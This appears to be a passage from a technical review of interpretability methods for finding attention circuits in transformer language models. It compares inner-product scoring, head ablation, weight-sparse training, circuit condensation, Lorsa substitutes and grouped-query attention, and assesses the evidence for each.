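A screen based on attention has to know in advance where the head should look. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, try to do without this by starting from the answers. Their hypothesis is that a component belongs to the circuit that distinguishes two answers if and only if it responds differently when the model processes those answers on their own. To score the components for "Mary" against "John":

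1. Run the model on each name alone and subtract the two final-layer vectors. This gives a direction that separates the answers.
2. Run the model on two contrasting prompts and record how each component's output changes.
3. Take the inner product of each change with the direction from step 1.

If the direction is (0.8, 0.6), a head whose output changes by (2, 1) scores 2.2. A head whose output changes by (−3, 4) scores 0, because that change, though larger, is perpendicular to the direction. The score therefore favours heads that write the answer. The head that marks "Sally" as following "Aunt" would score poorly because the mark is not the answer. A further calculation therefore assigns credit to earlier components by working back through each head's queries, keys and values.

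Saurez and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with those from EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks and four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured the gap between a circuit's performance and the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes, where 0 is perfect. Their method scored between 0.01 and 0.13, about as well as EAP, while EAP-IG did better in all eleven comparisons. This shows that inner products can be used to find circuits that perform well, without computing gradients. Because EAP and EAP-IG only approximate patching, the comparison doesn't show that inner products recover what patching each head would find.

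The method does provide some evidence about QK circuits. For each head, Saurez and colleagues recomputed the output with every combination of queries, keys and values from the two prompts, then credited each input with its average effect. In GPT-2 Small, the query accounted for most of the Name Movers' contribution. This local counterfactual separates where a head attends from what it copies, but it covers only the last position and measures the head's output only in the direction of the answer.

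The hypothesis itself is much less suited to QK circuits. When the model processes "Mary" alone, a head has no other word to attend to, so its attention pattern in that run doesn't show how it would pick "Mary" out of a sentence.

### How a missed head would show up

Screens can miss important heads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the attention ranking missed most of the matching heads. Some misses show up when the model keeps part of its ability after the selected heads are ablated. In Pythia-410M, ablating the top six heads in the spectral ranking lowered accuracy only from 3.7 to 2.1 percent, so Xu searched more widely and found the full set of 11.

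But accuracy falling to zero doesn't show that the list of heads is complete. Induction takes two steps, and removing either stops it. In Pythia-1B, ablating the three induction heads reduced accuracy to zero, and so did ablating eight previous-token heads outside that group, which means that either group would have looked like the whole circuit if tested alone.

Ablating heads that the screen rejected is more informative. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times, from different random starting points, to recall a code word from earlier in the text. In one version, the ranking picked four first-layer heads. Ablating them cut accuracy from 84 to 15 percent, while ablating four others in that layer had no effect. In a second version, the ranking picked four heads from the last two layers, and ablating them cut accuracy from 53 to 27 percent. Xu then ablated the second version's first-layer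 heads in the same four positions as those picked in the first, and accuracy fell to 25 percent. The ranking had therefore missed heads at least as important as the ones it picked.

Usually there is no second model to show which rejected heads are worth testing, but testing a random sample can help. If a screen rejects 1,000 heads and 20 of them matter, a random sample of 100 has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of the 20. If only 2 matter, the chance falls to 19 percent. A sufficiency test like the one in *A Implies B* could also reveal a missing step in the chain, but not backup heads that the selected heads don't need.

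### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with few connections, rather than searching for a small circuit in an ordinary model. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

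One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP writes two numbers at the opening mark. One indicates that a string opens there, and the other indicates which kind of mark it is. A later head reads the first number as its key and copies the second. The query is constant, so the head's score is simply

score = constant × (a string opens here)

The whole circuit has 9 connections. Its QK part uses one channel, whereas a head in GPT-2 Small can use up to 64.

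A second circuit closes lists of numbers, with one bracket for a flat list and two for a nested one. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head uses that average in its query. The later head's attention moves away from a fixed default position only if the average is high enough, so the softmax acts as a threshold.

This explanation predicts that the model will treat a long nested list as flat. In a made-up example, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two in 20 tokens also give 0.1. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model fails on long nested lists, and ordinary models of similar ability fail in the same way. This is good evidence for the explanation because they derived the prediction from the circuit and tested it by changing only the text.

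The main drawback is that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect the approach to produce frontier models, and they had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also acknowledge that replacing the parts outside a circuit with their averages is an imperfect test of whether the circuit is faithful.

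A circuit found in a sparse model may not explain how an ordinary model does the same task. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations between them. They changed the number that encodes the kind of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. But in the circuit described above, this number determines what the head copies, not where it attends. The test therefore suggests that the models represent quotation marks similarly, but it doesn't show whether their QK circuits match.

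### Condensing a circuit in an existing model

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts with a trained model and changes it just enough to make one behaviour depend on fewer connections. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the importance of every remaining connection with EAP-IG.
2. Cut the weakest 30 percent, so that they carry values from a contrasting prompt.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, until the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's predictions.
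4. Keep the cut if accuracy is within 5 points of the starting value and general prediction quality has dropped by at most 5 percent. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

Across four tasks and eight models of up to 4 billion parameters, the condensed circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models, and they were smaller in 30 of the 32 task-model combinations. Running the same search without training the adapter gave circuits on average 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so the reduction in size comes mainly from changing the model.

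Small circuits can be tested exhaustively, which was infeasible for the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues studied. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, and Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the 19 circuits with 13 or fewer connections. In 11 of these circuits, no smaller subset preserved the behaviour. In tests of pairs, every circuit examined, even those with only three connections, had at least one pair of connections whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects.

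The loss in capability is moderate. On text not used in the procedure, perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rose by a median of 9 percent. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original models on a median of 96.5 percent of test prompts.

A simplified model can reach the same answers by a different mechanism, and the results for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small suggest that the mechanism did change somewhat. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. It keeps the three main Name Movers but omits three of their eight backups, so it is easier to verify partly because it has less redundancy than the original model. Senthil Kumar also swapped the signal that determines which name the Name Movers avoid, using the same connections in both cases. The swap changed the answer as predicted in 93 percent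 of cases in the condensed circuit but only 64.5 percent in the unmodified model, so the explanation fits the simplified model better than the original.

The circuits also give little information about queries and keys, because all 12 heads in a layer share one input in this analysis. A connection into layer 9, for example, could affect any head there through its query, key or value. With shared inputs, GPT-2 Small has 2,041 possible connections. Giving every head separate query, key and value inputs would raise the number to 32,491. The procedure could presumably work on that larger graph, but the published results don't show how small the resulting circuits would be.

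### Replacing the attention layers

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a substitute for each attention layer without changing the original model. The substitute, called Lorsa, has thousands of heads, each writing along a single direction. Only the most active heads contribute at any position, and training minimises the squared difference between their combined output and the original layer's.

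One substitute head in Pythia-160M does induction only for the word "you". Its query mainly carries the identity of the current token, and its key indicates a "you" that followed the same token earlier. Two heads in the original model share this work almost equally, so testing either one alone could have underestimated that head's role. He et al. found that about a quarter of the substitute heads do work that several original heads share.

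Lorsa simplifies what a head copies much more than where it attends. He et al. wanted one-dimensional QK circuits, but performance dropped when they reduced the dimension, so they kept the original 64 dimensions in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Lorsa heads share query and key weights in groups of the same size, 64 or 128. Explaining why a Lorsa head attends to a token can therefore be as hard as for an original head.

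The substitute layers also have more heads to test. In Pythia-160M, 64 substitute heads are active per layer at each position, compared with 12 original heads. The substitute layers have eight times as many parameters as the original layers in both models. Explanations of individual heads generated by a language model were about as good as those for SAE features, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties in 24 comparisons.

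A substitute is trained to match a layer's output, so it could succeed while attending to different positions from the original, for example when several positions contain the same information. A feature in a substitute head's QK circuit may therefore not be part of any QK circuit in the original layer. To check, one has to intervene on the original heads.

### Does grouped-query attention make circuits smaller?

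A model's ordinary design might already determine how hard it is to test. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that Grouped Query Attention, with its shared keys and values, concentrates circuits in a few heads, and that this matters more than the model's size. As evidence, Venkatesh compares three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped attention. The table gives the number of ablations needed to remove 80 percent of each ability, with models ordered from smallest to largest.

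| Task | Pythia: 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5: 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Factual recall | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The two columns count different things, because ablating a shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disables all 6 or 7 heads that use it. The six ablations for induction in the 7-billion-parameter model could therefore disable up to 42 heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B.

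In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads for names and facts are in the first layer, where damage could spread to everything the model does. Venkatesh compared ablating these heads with ablating a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that not every ablation breaks the task, but disabling half or a quarter of the first layer's heads might still break most tasks. The same heads were critical for easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh takes as evidence of a stable circuit, but general damage would produce the same result.

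Even a fair count of ablations would measure how easily a task breaks rather than how much there is to explain, because a task that depends on many components can fail when only one is removed. Senthil Kumar reports that EAP-IG needed 798 connections to preserve performance at completing Python documentation in Qwen3-0.6B, which also uses Grouped Query Attention.

Model size also appears to matter within a family that shares keys across heads. In Qwen3-VL, removing the matching heads that Gandikota and colleagues found had much less effect in the largest model than in the smallest, which makes a necessity test less informative. The results for Pythia are mixed. Disrupting induction took more ablations in the larger of the two models that could do it, but the indirect-object task showed no steady trend with size.

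Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and that isolating the effect of attention would require models that are otherwise the same. The comparison is a good reason to test methods on both kinds of attention, but it is weak evidence that Grouped Query Attention makes large models easier to verify. The evidence is even weaker for QK circuits, because the ablations did not isolate them either.
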